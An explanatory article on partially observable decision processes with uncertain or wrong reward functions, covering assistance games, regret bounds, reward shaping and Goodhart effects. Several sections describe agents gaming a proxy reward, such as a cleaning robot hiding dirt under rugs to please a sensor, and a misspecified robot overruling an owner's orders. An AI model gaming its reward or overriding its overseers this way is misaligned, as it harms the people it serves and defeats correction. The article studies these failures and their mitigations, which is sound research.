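# Partially observable decision processes with learned or wrong reward functions: how reward errors change optimal behaviour

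## The model: hidden states, beliefs and a reward function with an unknown parameter

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of its surroundings. The agent receives observations, tracks how likely each possible state is, and picks actions that should earn the most reward over time. Engineers have applied POMDPs to robot navigation, machine maintenance and aircraft collision avoidance.

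In most of these uses, a designer writes the reward function and the agent takes it as given. Writing one for a household assistant is hard because people want different things and describe them badly. One response is to include a parameter in the reward function whose value only the user knows. The agent must infer that value from what the user says and does. A POMDP can treat this parameter like any other fact the agent cannot see. But the agent's conclusions depend on its model, which can be wrong in several places.

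### States, actions and rewards

The partially observable model extends a simpler one, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R.

A robot clears a table every evening. A mug on the table is either empty or has coffee in it, and the robot can carry it to the dishwasher or leave it. The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the robot's grip fails one time in twenty, the carry action moves the mug with probability 0.95. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. It could be 4 for carrying off an empty mug, −6 for carrying off an unfinished one, and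 0 for leaving it. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 one step from now is worth 3.6 now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. To find it, a planner computes Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, and picks the action with the highest Q in each state. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards.

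### Beliefs

Now suppose the robot's camera cannot see into the mug. A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. In place of the state, the agent has a belief b, a probability for every state, which it revises by Bayes' rule after each step:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

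The sum updates the old belief to account for possible changes of state. The factor O then multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that there is coffee left. It nudges the mug to feel its weight. The sensor reads "heavy" 80% of the time if there is coffee and 10% if there is none. After a "heavy" reading, the probability of coffee is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.89. If a second nudge straight afterwards reads "light", the probability falls to 0.64.

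If the mug holds coffee with probability p, the expected reward for carrying it away is 4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p, so the robot should carry it away only when p is below 0.4. At 0.64, it leaves the mug alone. But if an hour passed between the two readings, and owners finish their coffee within an hour a quarter of the time, the robot first lowers 0.89 to 0.67. The "light" reading then lowers it to 0.31, so the robot carries the mug away. The same readings lead to a different action because the transition model is different.

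Nudging the mug gives no reward itself. At the starting belief of 0.5, the robot's best option without nudging is to leave the mug, for a reward of 0, but nudging once and then taking the better action has an expected reward of 1.2 (ignoring discounting). Kaelbling and colleagues stress that POMDPs have no separate category for actions that gather information. Planning takes into account the information an action provides, along with its effect on the state and its reward. They also point out that the belief is a sufficient statistic, which means the agent could gain nothing by remembering more of its history.

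Both results assume a correct model. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent planning over beliefs seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the expected reward is real because a belief computed from a correct model matches the true probabilities, but this argument fails when the model is wrong.

The mathematics of partially observable decision processes came from control theory and operations research. Karl Johan Åström described the general problem in 1965. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* worked through a machine-maintenance case, in which a controller sees a machine's output but not its internal condition.

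### The reward parameter as part of the hidden state

Suppose the robot can now see that the mug is empty but cannot see whether the owner wants empty mugs cleared or left out for a second cup. The reward parameter θ is 1 if the owner wants them cleared and 0 if the owner wants them left. The reward for carrying the mug becomes 10θ − 6, which is 4 for the first owner and −6 for the second. Leaving the mug still earns 0. A reward function that depends on θ in this way, written R(s, a, θ), is called a parameterised reward function.

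Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, built a POMDP in which the only hidden state is the user's preferences, which never change. The system can ask the user questions, with a penalty for each one, and it treats the answers as noisy observations. At some point it stops asking and makes a decision.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour, rather than answers to questions, to infer the reward function the agent is optimising. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Many reward functions usually fit the same actions, so Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior over reward functions and update it with each action they observe.

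*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses coffee to illustrate the two objections to IRL that led to assistance games. First, a robot that learns that its owner likes coffee should fetch coffee for the owner, not come to want coffee itself. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as if alone, so it doesn't account for teaching. Someone showing a robot around a kitchen does things they wouldn't do if they only wanted coffee quickly. In an assistance game (originally called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", or CIRL), the human and the robot both act and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ.

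Finding the best pair of policies for such a game reduces to solving a single POMDP whose hidden state combines the world state with θ. This POMDP is hard to solve because the planner must choose a rule for the human that gives an action for every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With four human actions and ten values of θ, there are more than a million rules. Many researchers instead fix a model of human behaviour and solve only for the robot's policy. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call the result an assistance POMDP and use this approach to train a building assistant in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

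The supervision POMDP narrows the human's part to giving orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, define it as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, R, T, P₀, γ⟩. Here Θ is the set of reward parameters under consideration, and P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ. The other symbols keep their meanings, except that R now takes θ as an input. Play runs as follows:

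1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from P₀. The human knows θ and the robot does not.
2. The human orders an action.
3. The robot observes the world state and the order, updates its belief about θ, and takes whichever action it chooses, ordered or not.
4. The action determines the reward R(s, a, θ) and, through T, the next state. Play returns to step 2.

The robot never observes the reward; if it did, it could infer θ directly. It aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of R(s, a, θ), averaging over θ according to its belief.

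To learn from orders, the robot needs a model of the person who gives them. The usual choice is a noisily rational human, who orders action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a; θ)/β). When β is near zero, the person almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, the orders are nearly random. For a given β, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. On a single evening with β = 2, an owner who wants the mug cleared has 4 at stake and gives the right order 88% of the time, while one who wants it left has 6 at stake and gives the right order 95% of the time.

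### When uncertainty about the reward matters

Suppose the owner is away and will never say whether they want the mug cleared, and the robot starts out 70% sure that they do. The expected reward for carrying is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so the robot carries the mug. Its doubt doesn't affect this choice, because it would also carry the mug if it were certain the reward was 1.

For MDPs in general, the best policy under uncertainty about the reward function is the best policy for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove this using the fact that a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. The value is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward multiplied by the number of times the agent can expect to visit it, with later visits discounted. Averaging over possible reward functions replaces each reward by its mean and leaves the visit counts unchanged.

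Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this to a robot that has finished learning. In their example, the robot watches a person make two office supplies, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person prefers paperclips to staples. When the person makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below one third, with every value in that range equally likely. From then on it acts as though θ were one sixth.

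The proof requires the policy to be independent of the true reward. If an agent can still learn, its actions depend on what it observes. If those observations depend on θ, its actions will be correlated with the true reward, and the average reward function leaves out that correlation.

If the owner is home, the robot can wait for an order before acting. If the order is "leave it", the probability that the owner wants the mug cleared drops from 0.7 to 0.23, the expected reward for carrying it falls to about −3.7, and the robot leaves the mug. If the order is "carry it", the probability rises to 0.98 and the robot carries the mug. Waiting has an expected reward of 2.38, compared with 1 for acting at once. This would rise to 2.8 if the owner never gave a wrong order.

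A person who reaches for an off switch can inform the agent in the same way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that the shortcut of using the average reward fails here because being switched off is evidence that the agent has misjudged what the person wants. A power cut also stops the agent, but it is not evidence about θ.

### Where errors enter

All these calculations took the robot's model to be right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops that assumption by drawing the agent's reward function separately from the human's, so that the two can differ for every value of θ. The reward function is one of five places where an error can enter:

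- The reward formula. If a programmer types 10θ + 6 where 10θ − 6 was meant, carrying the mug earns a positive reward whatever θ is. The robot then carries it after any order, because no belief about θ could make leaving it the better choice.
- The set of parameters considered. Suppose the owner wants mugs cleared on weekdays and left at weekends, while the robot allows only for owners who always want one or the other. Five weekday orders to carry make it all but certain that θ = 1, and on Saturday it overrules the order to leave the mug. Further weeks only make it surer. This is misspecification: the model rules out the truth, so evidence alone cannot correct it.
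- The prior. A robot that starts out 99.9% sure that the owner wants the mug cleared will overrule the first three orders to leave it, and comply with the fourth. A lopsided prior is the mildest of these errors when the rest of the model is sound, since enough evidence overcomes it. A prior of exactly zero on the truth is different, because Bayes' rule can never raise it.
- The model of how the person chooses. Let the robot assume β = 20, a very careless owner, when the true value is 2. An order to leave the mug now lowers the probability that the owner wants it cleared only from 0.70 to 0.65, and the robot carries it off. Getting the amount of noise right is not enough either. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two block structures. One move is the only good one for the first structure, and one of two equally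 good moves for the second. Seeing it can at most double the odds on the first structure, provided the robot assumes that the person is simply getting on with the job. If the robot began with less than a one-third probability on the first structure, nothing the person does can stop it from building the second. A robot that expects people to choose moves for what they convey can escape the trap.
- The model of what the person sees. From the doorway, the owner takes a half-full mug for an empty one and says "carry it". If the robot assumes that the owner can see the coffee, it will conclude that the owner wants even unfinished mugs cleared. The robot's own actions can also affect the owner's view. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the human, too, sees only part of the state, and the assistant can take actions that leave the human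 with a less informative signal about it.

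## How a wrong reward function changes the best plan

Suppose a designer gives an agent the wrong reward function but a correct model of how its actions change the world and how reliable its observations are. The agent treats the reward function as settled and follows the best policy for it. The designer loses true reward only if the error changes that policy. A large error may leave the policy unchanged while a much smaller one changes it.

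### Regions and borders

Ramachandran and Amir's proof about average rewards used the fact that a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. In symbols,

V(π) = Σ w(s, a) · R(s, a)

where the weight w(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. A new reward function leaves the weights unchanged. This holds in a POMDP too. A POMDP policy chooses actions from past observations, and because the agent never observes its reward, a new reward function gives it nothing new to react to.

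If the reward function is linear in a parameter, as 10θ − 6 was for the mug, each policy's value plotted against the parameter is a straight line. The best achievable value at each point is the height of the highest line there. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this upper surface as piecewise linear and convex, meaning it consists of straight segments and its slope increases where they meet. The optimal policy stays the same along a segment and changes at a corner, where two policies tie.

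If the same policy is optimal at two parameter values, it is optimal everywhere between them, because each policy's value is a straight line in the parameter, and a rival's line that is no higher at either end cannot be higher in the middle. With several parameters, these intervals become regions with flat borders. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, in *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs*, approximate the best policies for every weighting of several objectives by solving a series of ordinary POMDPs, each with one weighting. A reward error cannot change the plan if it is smaller than the margin between the reward function and the border of its region. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies this margin and uses the term "reward regions".

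### An example: check or act

A household robot finds a bag of laundry. With probability 0.8 everything in it can go in the washing machine, and washing it is worth 10. Otherwise the bag contains a wool jumper, and washing it costs L. The true value of L is 40. The robot may scan the bag once before deciding. The scan costs 1 and gives the right answer, "safe" or "wool", 90% of the time. Leaving the bag alone is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, the robot has three sensible plans:

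- Wash at once. The expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2L, or 8 − 0.2L.
- Check first, and wash only after a "safe" reading. The robot washes a safe load with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and a jumper with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The expected reward is 7.2 − 0.02L − 1, or 6.2 − 0.02L.
- Leave the bag, for 0.

With L = 40, checking first is worth 5.4 and the other two plans are worth 0. Checking first is the best plan for L between 10, where it is worth the same as washing immediately, and 310, where its value falls to zero.

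A designer who types 300 instead of 40 makes an error of 260 but loses no reward. Typing 9 is an error of only 31, but it makes the robot wash at once. The robot's expected reward is then 6.2 under the mistyped reward function but 0 under the true one, so the regret is 5.4.

Typing 0 would also give a loss of 5.4. Once the typed value is on the wrong side of the border at 10, the loss depends only on how far the true L is from that border. If the true L were 11, typing 9 would give a loss of just 0.18. A designer who is unsure of L can type 160, which is 150 from either border of the wide region.

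The values of L at which the best plan changes depend on the environment. In a new home where half the bags contain wool, checking is worth 1.5 with L = 40 and remains the best plan. With L = 300, checking is worth −11.5, so the robot leaves every bag and the owner loses 1.5 per bag. Nobody could have predicted this from the robot's behaviour in the first home, which was the same as it would have been with the right penalty.

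Two policies can also score almost the same under the wrong reward function and very differently under the right one, because the two functions apply different rewards to the same weights. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a small room with four patches of dirt and a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. One hand-written policy covered the dirt with rugs, and another carried it to a bin. Over 20 random layouts, the rug policy's final sensor score averaged 24.0 and the bin policy's averaged 23.9. Under the true reward, which counted the patches of dirt that reached the bin, they averaged 0.0 and 3.6.

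### A bound on the loss

If no reward is off by more than ε, regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in any environment. The proof takes a few lines. Let V be value under the true rewards and V̂ value under the rewards as written. At each step the two differ by at most ε, so over a whole run they differ by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ) for any one policy. Let π* be the policy that is best under the true rewards and π̂ the one the agent follows because it is best under the written rewards. Then

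V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps replace one reward function with the other, and each add ε/(1 − γ) to the bound. The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest V̂ of all available policies. The argument does not depend on the agent seeing the state, so the bound also holds for POMDPs as long as both policies use the same observations.

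With ε = 0.5, the bound is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Both amount to an average loss of 2ε, or 1, per step. An agent can lose that much. For example, a robot might choose every evening between a job worth 1 and a job worth 0, using a reward function that undervalues the first by 0.5 and overvalues the second by 0.5. Both jobs then appear to be worth 0.5, and a robot that always chooses the second job loses 1 every evening.

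*Model approximation* (2024), a chapter of online notes on decision processes, derives the same bound with an extra term for errors in the transition model. These errors can be more serious than reward errors. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) restates a lemma for agents that keep only a summary of their observations. An error of ε in the rewards shifts the estimate of the best achievable value by at most ε/(1 − γ), but the term for errors in predicting what comes next has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. With γ = 0.99, that multiplies the error by 10,000 instead of 100. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) covers errors in the value function itself. It tightens a guarantee by Dimitri Bertsekas that small errors of this kind cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

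In practice the regret is often far below 2ε/(1 − γ). The laundry task can incur the penalty L only once, so the bound there is 2ε. If the designer types 300 for L, the bound is 520 and the regret is 0. If the designer types 9, the bound is 62 and the regret is 5.4.

The bound is too high partly because it assumes the largest error occurs at every step. A robot that types in 9 for the jumper is wrong by 31 only when it washes a jumper, which happens 20% of the time if it washes at once and 2% of the time if it checks. The error therefore adds 6.2 to the apparent value of washing at once and 0.62 to that of checking. The bound also adds the errors in the two policies' values together, as if one value were too high and the other too low. Here both are too high, so only the difference of 5.58 can affect the robot's choice.

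*Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) gives a case with a much wider gap between the worst error and the errors that matter. A shop can stock up to 500 items. Its model underestimates the cost of holding an item, at 3.8 instead of 4, and overestimates demand. At full stock, the error in holding costs is 100. But the policy the shop computes never orders enough to raise stock above two items, so after an initial period the error is at most 0.4. Bozkurt and colleagues divide the mismatch at each stock level by a weight that grows with the cost there, which gives a substantially tighter bound over the range of stock levels the shop uses.

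Some studies test sensitivity to reward errors by changing the rewards and solving the problem again. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) does this for a POMDP that decides when to intervene as errors spread through a digital twin, a simulated copy of a physical system. The study scaled all the rewards, scaled only the penalties, and added random noise, with 200 simulated runs per policy each time. The POMDP planner mostly kept its rank, below a planner that could see the state and above simpler methods. This supports the choice of method, but it is weaker evidence about how any one plan would perform under wrong rewards, because the planner computed a new plan for each set of rewards.

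### How a reward error changes what the agent finds out

A reward error can change how an agent acts and, if the agent sees only part of the state, how much information it gathers before acting. Checking the laundry, like nudging the mug, is worthwhile only if the reading might change the robot's decision, and whether it might depends on L.

With L = 40, a check would raise the robot's expected reward by 6.4 if nothing were deducted for checking. This gain shrinks as L moves away from 40 in either direction, and at L = 10 and L = 310 it equals the 1 point deducted for a check. The gain is zero when L is below about 4.4, because the robot would wash the bag even after a "wool" reading, and when L is above 360, because it would leave the bag even after a "safe" reading. Exaggerating a penalty is therefore not a reliable way to make an agent more careful, since past a certain point the agent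 stops investigating and gives up on the task.

Now let the robot check twice if it likes, with independent readings. The true L is still 40.

| L as typed | Plan with at most one check | Regret | Plan with at most two checks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | wash at once | 5.4 | wash at once | 5.4 |
| 9 | wash at once | 5.4 | check, and check again after "wool" | 0.26 |
| 40 | check | 0 | check once | 0 |
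| 300 | check | 0 | check, and check again after "safe" | 0.74 |
| 400 | leave the bag | 5.4 | check, and check again after "safe" | 0.74 |

A robot that underrates the damage to the jumper checks again after bad news, while one that overrates it checks again after good news. The extra plans also create more damage values at which the best plan changes. Entering 300 for the damage now loses some reward, where before it lost none, and entering 9 now loses only a little.

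*Attention when you need* (2025) models an agent that watches for a signal and chooses a continuous level of attention, a, at each step. Its next observation is right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so with no attention it is right half the time. Attention carries a penalty that grows with a, which the agent weighs against a reward for catching the signal and a penalty for false alarms. If the laundry robot could choose its accuracy in the same way, each extra percentage point would be worth 0.16 to it with L = 40 and 0.68 with L = 300. Any error in L would then change the accuracy it chooses. Small errors would still lose little reward, because near the best level of accuracy, the benefit of a little more accuracy roughly equals the added penalty.

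The discount factor γ has a similar effect. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, solve a two-coin problem in which a hidden state determines which coin is better. One coin wins with probability 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the state, and the other with probability 0.55 or 0.45. Playing the first coin reveals more about the state, so the optimal policy sometimes plays it even when the other is slightly more likely to win. As γ rises, the policy does this over a wider range of beliefs, because there is more time to use the information. A designer who sets γ too low gets an agent that explores too little, even if every reward is right.

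### Changes that do no harm

Typing 300 for 40 was harmless because of the particular numbers in the first home, but some changes are harmless in every environment. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, such as 2, multiplies every policy's value by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged. The factor has to apply to every reward, since doubling only the penalties would change L relative to the rest. A negative factor reverses the ranking, so the agent chooses the policy that was worst under the original rewards.

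Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the best plan, but it can change what an agent infers from a person's behaviour. A noisily rational human picks actions with probabilities that depend on Q/β, where Q is the action's value and β is the level of noise in the person's choices. If an agent doubles the rewards in its model of the person without changing β, it will draw the same inferences as if it had halved β, and so will overestimate how reliable the person is.

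Adding the same constant k to the reward at every step raises every policy's value by k/(1 − γ), so the policies' ranking doesn't change. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if a model doubles every true cost and adds one, its best policy is still optimal under the true costs, though a standard bound on the loss may be positive. They tighten the bound by choosing the best rescaling and shift before comparing costs.

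Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best plan if the agent can end the episode, because different plans then collect the constant a different number of times. Checking the laundry before deciding takes two steps, while deciding at once takes one. Suppose the designer subtracts 6 per step to make the robot hurry. The value of checking first falls from 5.4 to −6.6, and the value of washing or leaving the bag at once falls from 0 to −6, so the robot stops checking. A bonus can be worse. If the robot can check any number of times and earns 2 extra per step, each check gives a net reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, checking forever has a value of 100, and the robot never decides about the laundry. Adding the constant at every step forever after the episode ends would restore the original ranking of plans.

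Reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress so that an agent learns faster, can also be a harmless change, though less obviously. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, however, Klassen (2016) recounts a well-known failure in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead. The agent received a reward for moving towards the goal and no matching penalty for moving away, so it gained a little reward with each circle.

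Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace bugs in learned behaviour to shaping rewards of the wrong form. If the designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that rates how promising each state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, the best policy stays the same, however poorly the designer chose Φ.

With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the robot gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering the kitchen and −5 for leaving. If it goes in and straight out again, the discounted total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If it instead got a bonus of 4.5 for entering and no penalty for leaving, pacing in and out forever would give a discounted total of 23.7, far more than the 4 for clearing a mug.

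The same cancellation happens over any path. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the potential added at each step is subtracted at the next, so after T steps the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy cannot affect Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes as T grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the episode ends, however, no later step cancels the last potential, so a robot that finishes in the kitchen would keep a bonus for being there. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero.

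*Reward Shaping*, another chapter of the notes on decision processes, credits Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975. It adds that shaping does not change a policy's regret, meaning its gap from the best policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues proved a partial converse, that no other additive change is safe for every possible set of transition probabilities. In a single known environment, many other changes may be safe, as the wide range for L shows.

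In a POMDP, the potential can depend on the agent's belief instead of the state. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) uses such a potential to speed up planning for an agent that searches for the source of a smell. This works because a quantity that depends only on the current belief adds the same amount to the value of every action. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for potentials that depend on the history of states visited. Potentials that depend on the action are riskier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one method for turning any reward into such a potential can change the optimal policy.

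A designer might want to reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty. If L were truly 5, the laundry robot should wash at once, because that has a value of 7 and checking first has a value of only 6.1. A flat bonus of 2 for checking would make the robot check first, and the owner would get 0.9 less per bag. A potential that rises with the robot's confidence adds a bonus when a reading makes the robot more certain and subtracts it when the task ends, so the robot still washes at once.

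Shaping with a potential on the hidden state also leaves a planner's best plan unchanged, because the shaping terms cancel in the same way. But if the agent can see the shaping reward as it arrives, the reward becomes an extra observation. A robot that receives a bonus whenever the bag is safe no longer needs the scanner, and it may behave quite differently once the bonus is removed.

Reward shaping preserves mistakes in the original reward function. Osei used shaping to help a neural network learn from the dirt sensor, but the trained agent still hid dirt under rugs and delivered none to the bin.

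### Regret when nobody could have known

A robot that could see into the laundry bag would wash the safe loads and leave the rest, for an average of 8. The actual robot can't see inside and averages 5.4 at best. The difference of 2.6 comes from not seeing, and no correction to the reward function would recover it.

Hirling and colleagues measure regret against an agent that sees the state, which suits their comparison of strategies for learning about the state. By that measure, the laundry robot's regret is 2.6 with the right penalty, 2.6 with a penalty of 300 and 8 with a penalty of 9. To isolate the effect of the reward error, we have to compare the robot with the best policy that uses the same observations, which gives regrets of 0, 0 and 5.4.

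Limiting the comparison to policies with the same observations is not quite enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn a proxy goal because it usually matches the true one in training. For agents that see only part of the state, the paper compares a policy with the best permitted policy in each situation separately and then averages. Washing every bag without looking and leaving every bag are both permitted policies. The first is ideal for safe bags and the second for bags with wool, so the standard of comparison is again 8, although no single permitted policy reaches it. The paper splits the gap between a policy and this standard into the shortfall from the best single policy and an "irreducible" part that no permitted policy could avoid. For the robot that washes at once, these are 5.4 and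 2.6.

The distinction between irreducible and avoidable regret also affects training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues favour a method in which an adversary finds the situations where the agent's regret is highest, so that the agent has to improve there. If a large part of that regret is irreducible, the agent can do nothing about it and has no incentive to fix smaller, avoidable losses elsewhere.

Being unable to observe the state directly can reduce reward by much less than good planning increases it. In the digital-twin study, the loss was about 5.5 units of reward, while planning with a full belief over states, instead of treating the most likely state as certain, gained about 21.

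## What happens when a flawed reward is optimised harder

If training goes on long enough, it ends at the best policy for the reward function it uses, even if that function is wrong. A learning algorithm starts with a poor policy and gradually improves it. When the reward is only a proxy, early gains in the proxy often raise the true reward too, but later ones may lower it.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, exam results track what students know until students have a strong enough reason to cheat.

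### Why the true reward rises and then falls

A cleaning robot can carry a patch of dirt to the bin, cover it with a rug, or leave it. The owner wants dirt in the bin, so the true reward is 1 for the bin and 0 for the other two. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that detects visible dirt, with a small deduction for the robot's time. It is 1 for the rug, 0.9 for the bin and 0 for leaving the dirt.

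The untrained robot puts dirt in the bin, puts it under the rug and leaves it lying about a third of the time each, for an average true reward of 0.33. At first, it gains the most proxy reward by leaving less dirt lying about, so training makes it use both the bin and the rug more often. Once it never leaves dirt, it can gain more proxy reward only by using the rug instead of the bin, and the true reward falls to 0.

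*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains this pattern with geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its weights w(s, a), the discounted visit counts for each state-action pair. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the achievable points fill a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's value rises as its point moves in that direction.

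For the cleaning robot, the solid is a triangle with one corner per action. Adding a constant to all three rewards does not change how policies rank, so we can subtract each reward function's average. In the order bin, rug, leave, the true reward becomes (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) and the proxy becomes (0.27, 0.37, −0.63). The angle between these directions is 65°, which is less than 90°, so a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

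The robot moves in that direction until it reaches the edge of the triangle, at 47% bin and 53% rug, where the true reward is 0.47. This is the turning point, because the robot already never leaves dirt and the steepest remaining route runs along the edge to the rug corner.

In larger problems, the path hits one face of the solid after another. Each time, it bends further from the proxy's direction, and the true reward may start to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

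Real training algorithms follow this path only roughly. Karwowski and colleagues used two methods with adjustable optimisation strength. In this one-state example, both choose each action with probability proportional to exp(proxy reward/α), where a smaller α means harder optimisation. The robot uses the bin 42% of the time at α = 0.5, 27% at α = 0.1 and less than 1% at α = 0.02.

### How often the true reward fell

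Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy harder first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent could slip over, trees, and MDPs with random transitions and up to 512 states. The agent saw the full state in all of them. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised every proxy at a range of strengths. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

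That figure includes falls of any size, and it depends on how the researchers sampled the proxies. They used random blends, whereas a designer's proxy usually errs systematically, for example by rewarding whatever a sensor can see. The figure shows that the effect can occur without special construction, but it doesn't estimate how often real designers will encounter it.

In further runs, falls were larger for proxies at a wider angle from the true reward, with a correlation of 0.29. They were also slightly larger when later rewards counted for more. The number of states had no significant effect, so there was no sign that the problem fades in larger environments.

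### When to stop

Suppose a designer does not know the true reward but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward. The true reward can fall only if that angle exceeds 90°, so the step is safe whenever φ is at most 90° − θ. Karwowski and colleagues express this as a test on quantities the designer can compute. Training should continue only while

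[J₁(π′) − J₁(π)] / ‖η′ − η‖ ≥ sin θ · ‖R₁‖

Here J₁ is value under the proxy, η and η′ are the points for the policies before and after the step, and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector after removing any part that cannot affect how policies rank. If a step fails the test, it would lower the value under some reward function within θ of the proxy. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks throughout training, stopping at the first failure gives the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true reward.

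The cleaning robot's path makes an angle of 0° with the proxy at first and 85° along the edge. With θ = 65°, the limit is 25°, so training stops at the edge and keeps the true reward of 0.47. But an owner who wanted only dirt under rugs would have a reward 55° from the proxy, within the 65° that the rule must allow for. Stopping at the edge gives this owner 0.53, while further training would have given 1. The guarantee also depends on a correct bound on the angle. A designer who wrongly believed that θ was 5° would let training run all the way to the rug corner.

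In the test environments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But compared with training to the end, it lost an average of about 10% of the true reward in the random MDPs and 44% in the cliff grids. The median loss in the random MDPs was only about 0.1%, so most of the average loss came from a minority of runs. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the method suits cases where avoiding a fall is essential. They also propose, but do not test, getting a better estimate of the reward whenever the rule would otherwise stop training.

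The safety argument uses only angles and the fact that value is linear in the weights, so it holds in a POMDP too. Applying it would be harder, because the designer would need to know how often the agent visits states it cannot observe. If the agent reacts only to its latest observation, the achievable points may form an irregular shape. On an irregular path, the rule may stop optimisation too soon, but it still prevents a fall in true value.

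### Can a proxy be safe however hard the agent optimises it?

Designers would not need a stopping rule if they could find a proxy that never improved at the expense of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a pair of reward functions "hackable" if some available change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and "unhackable" if no such change exists.

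In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms that scores higher on it is never worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

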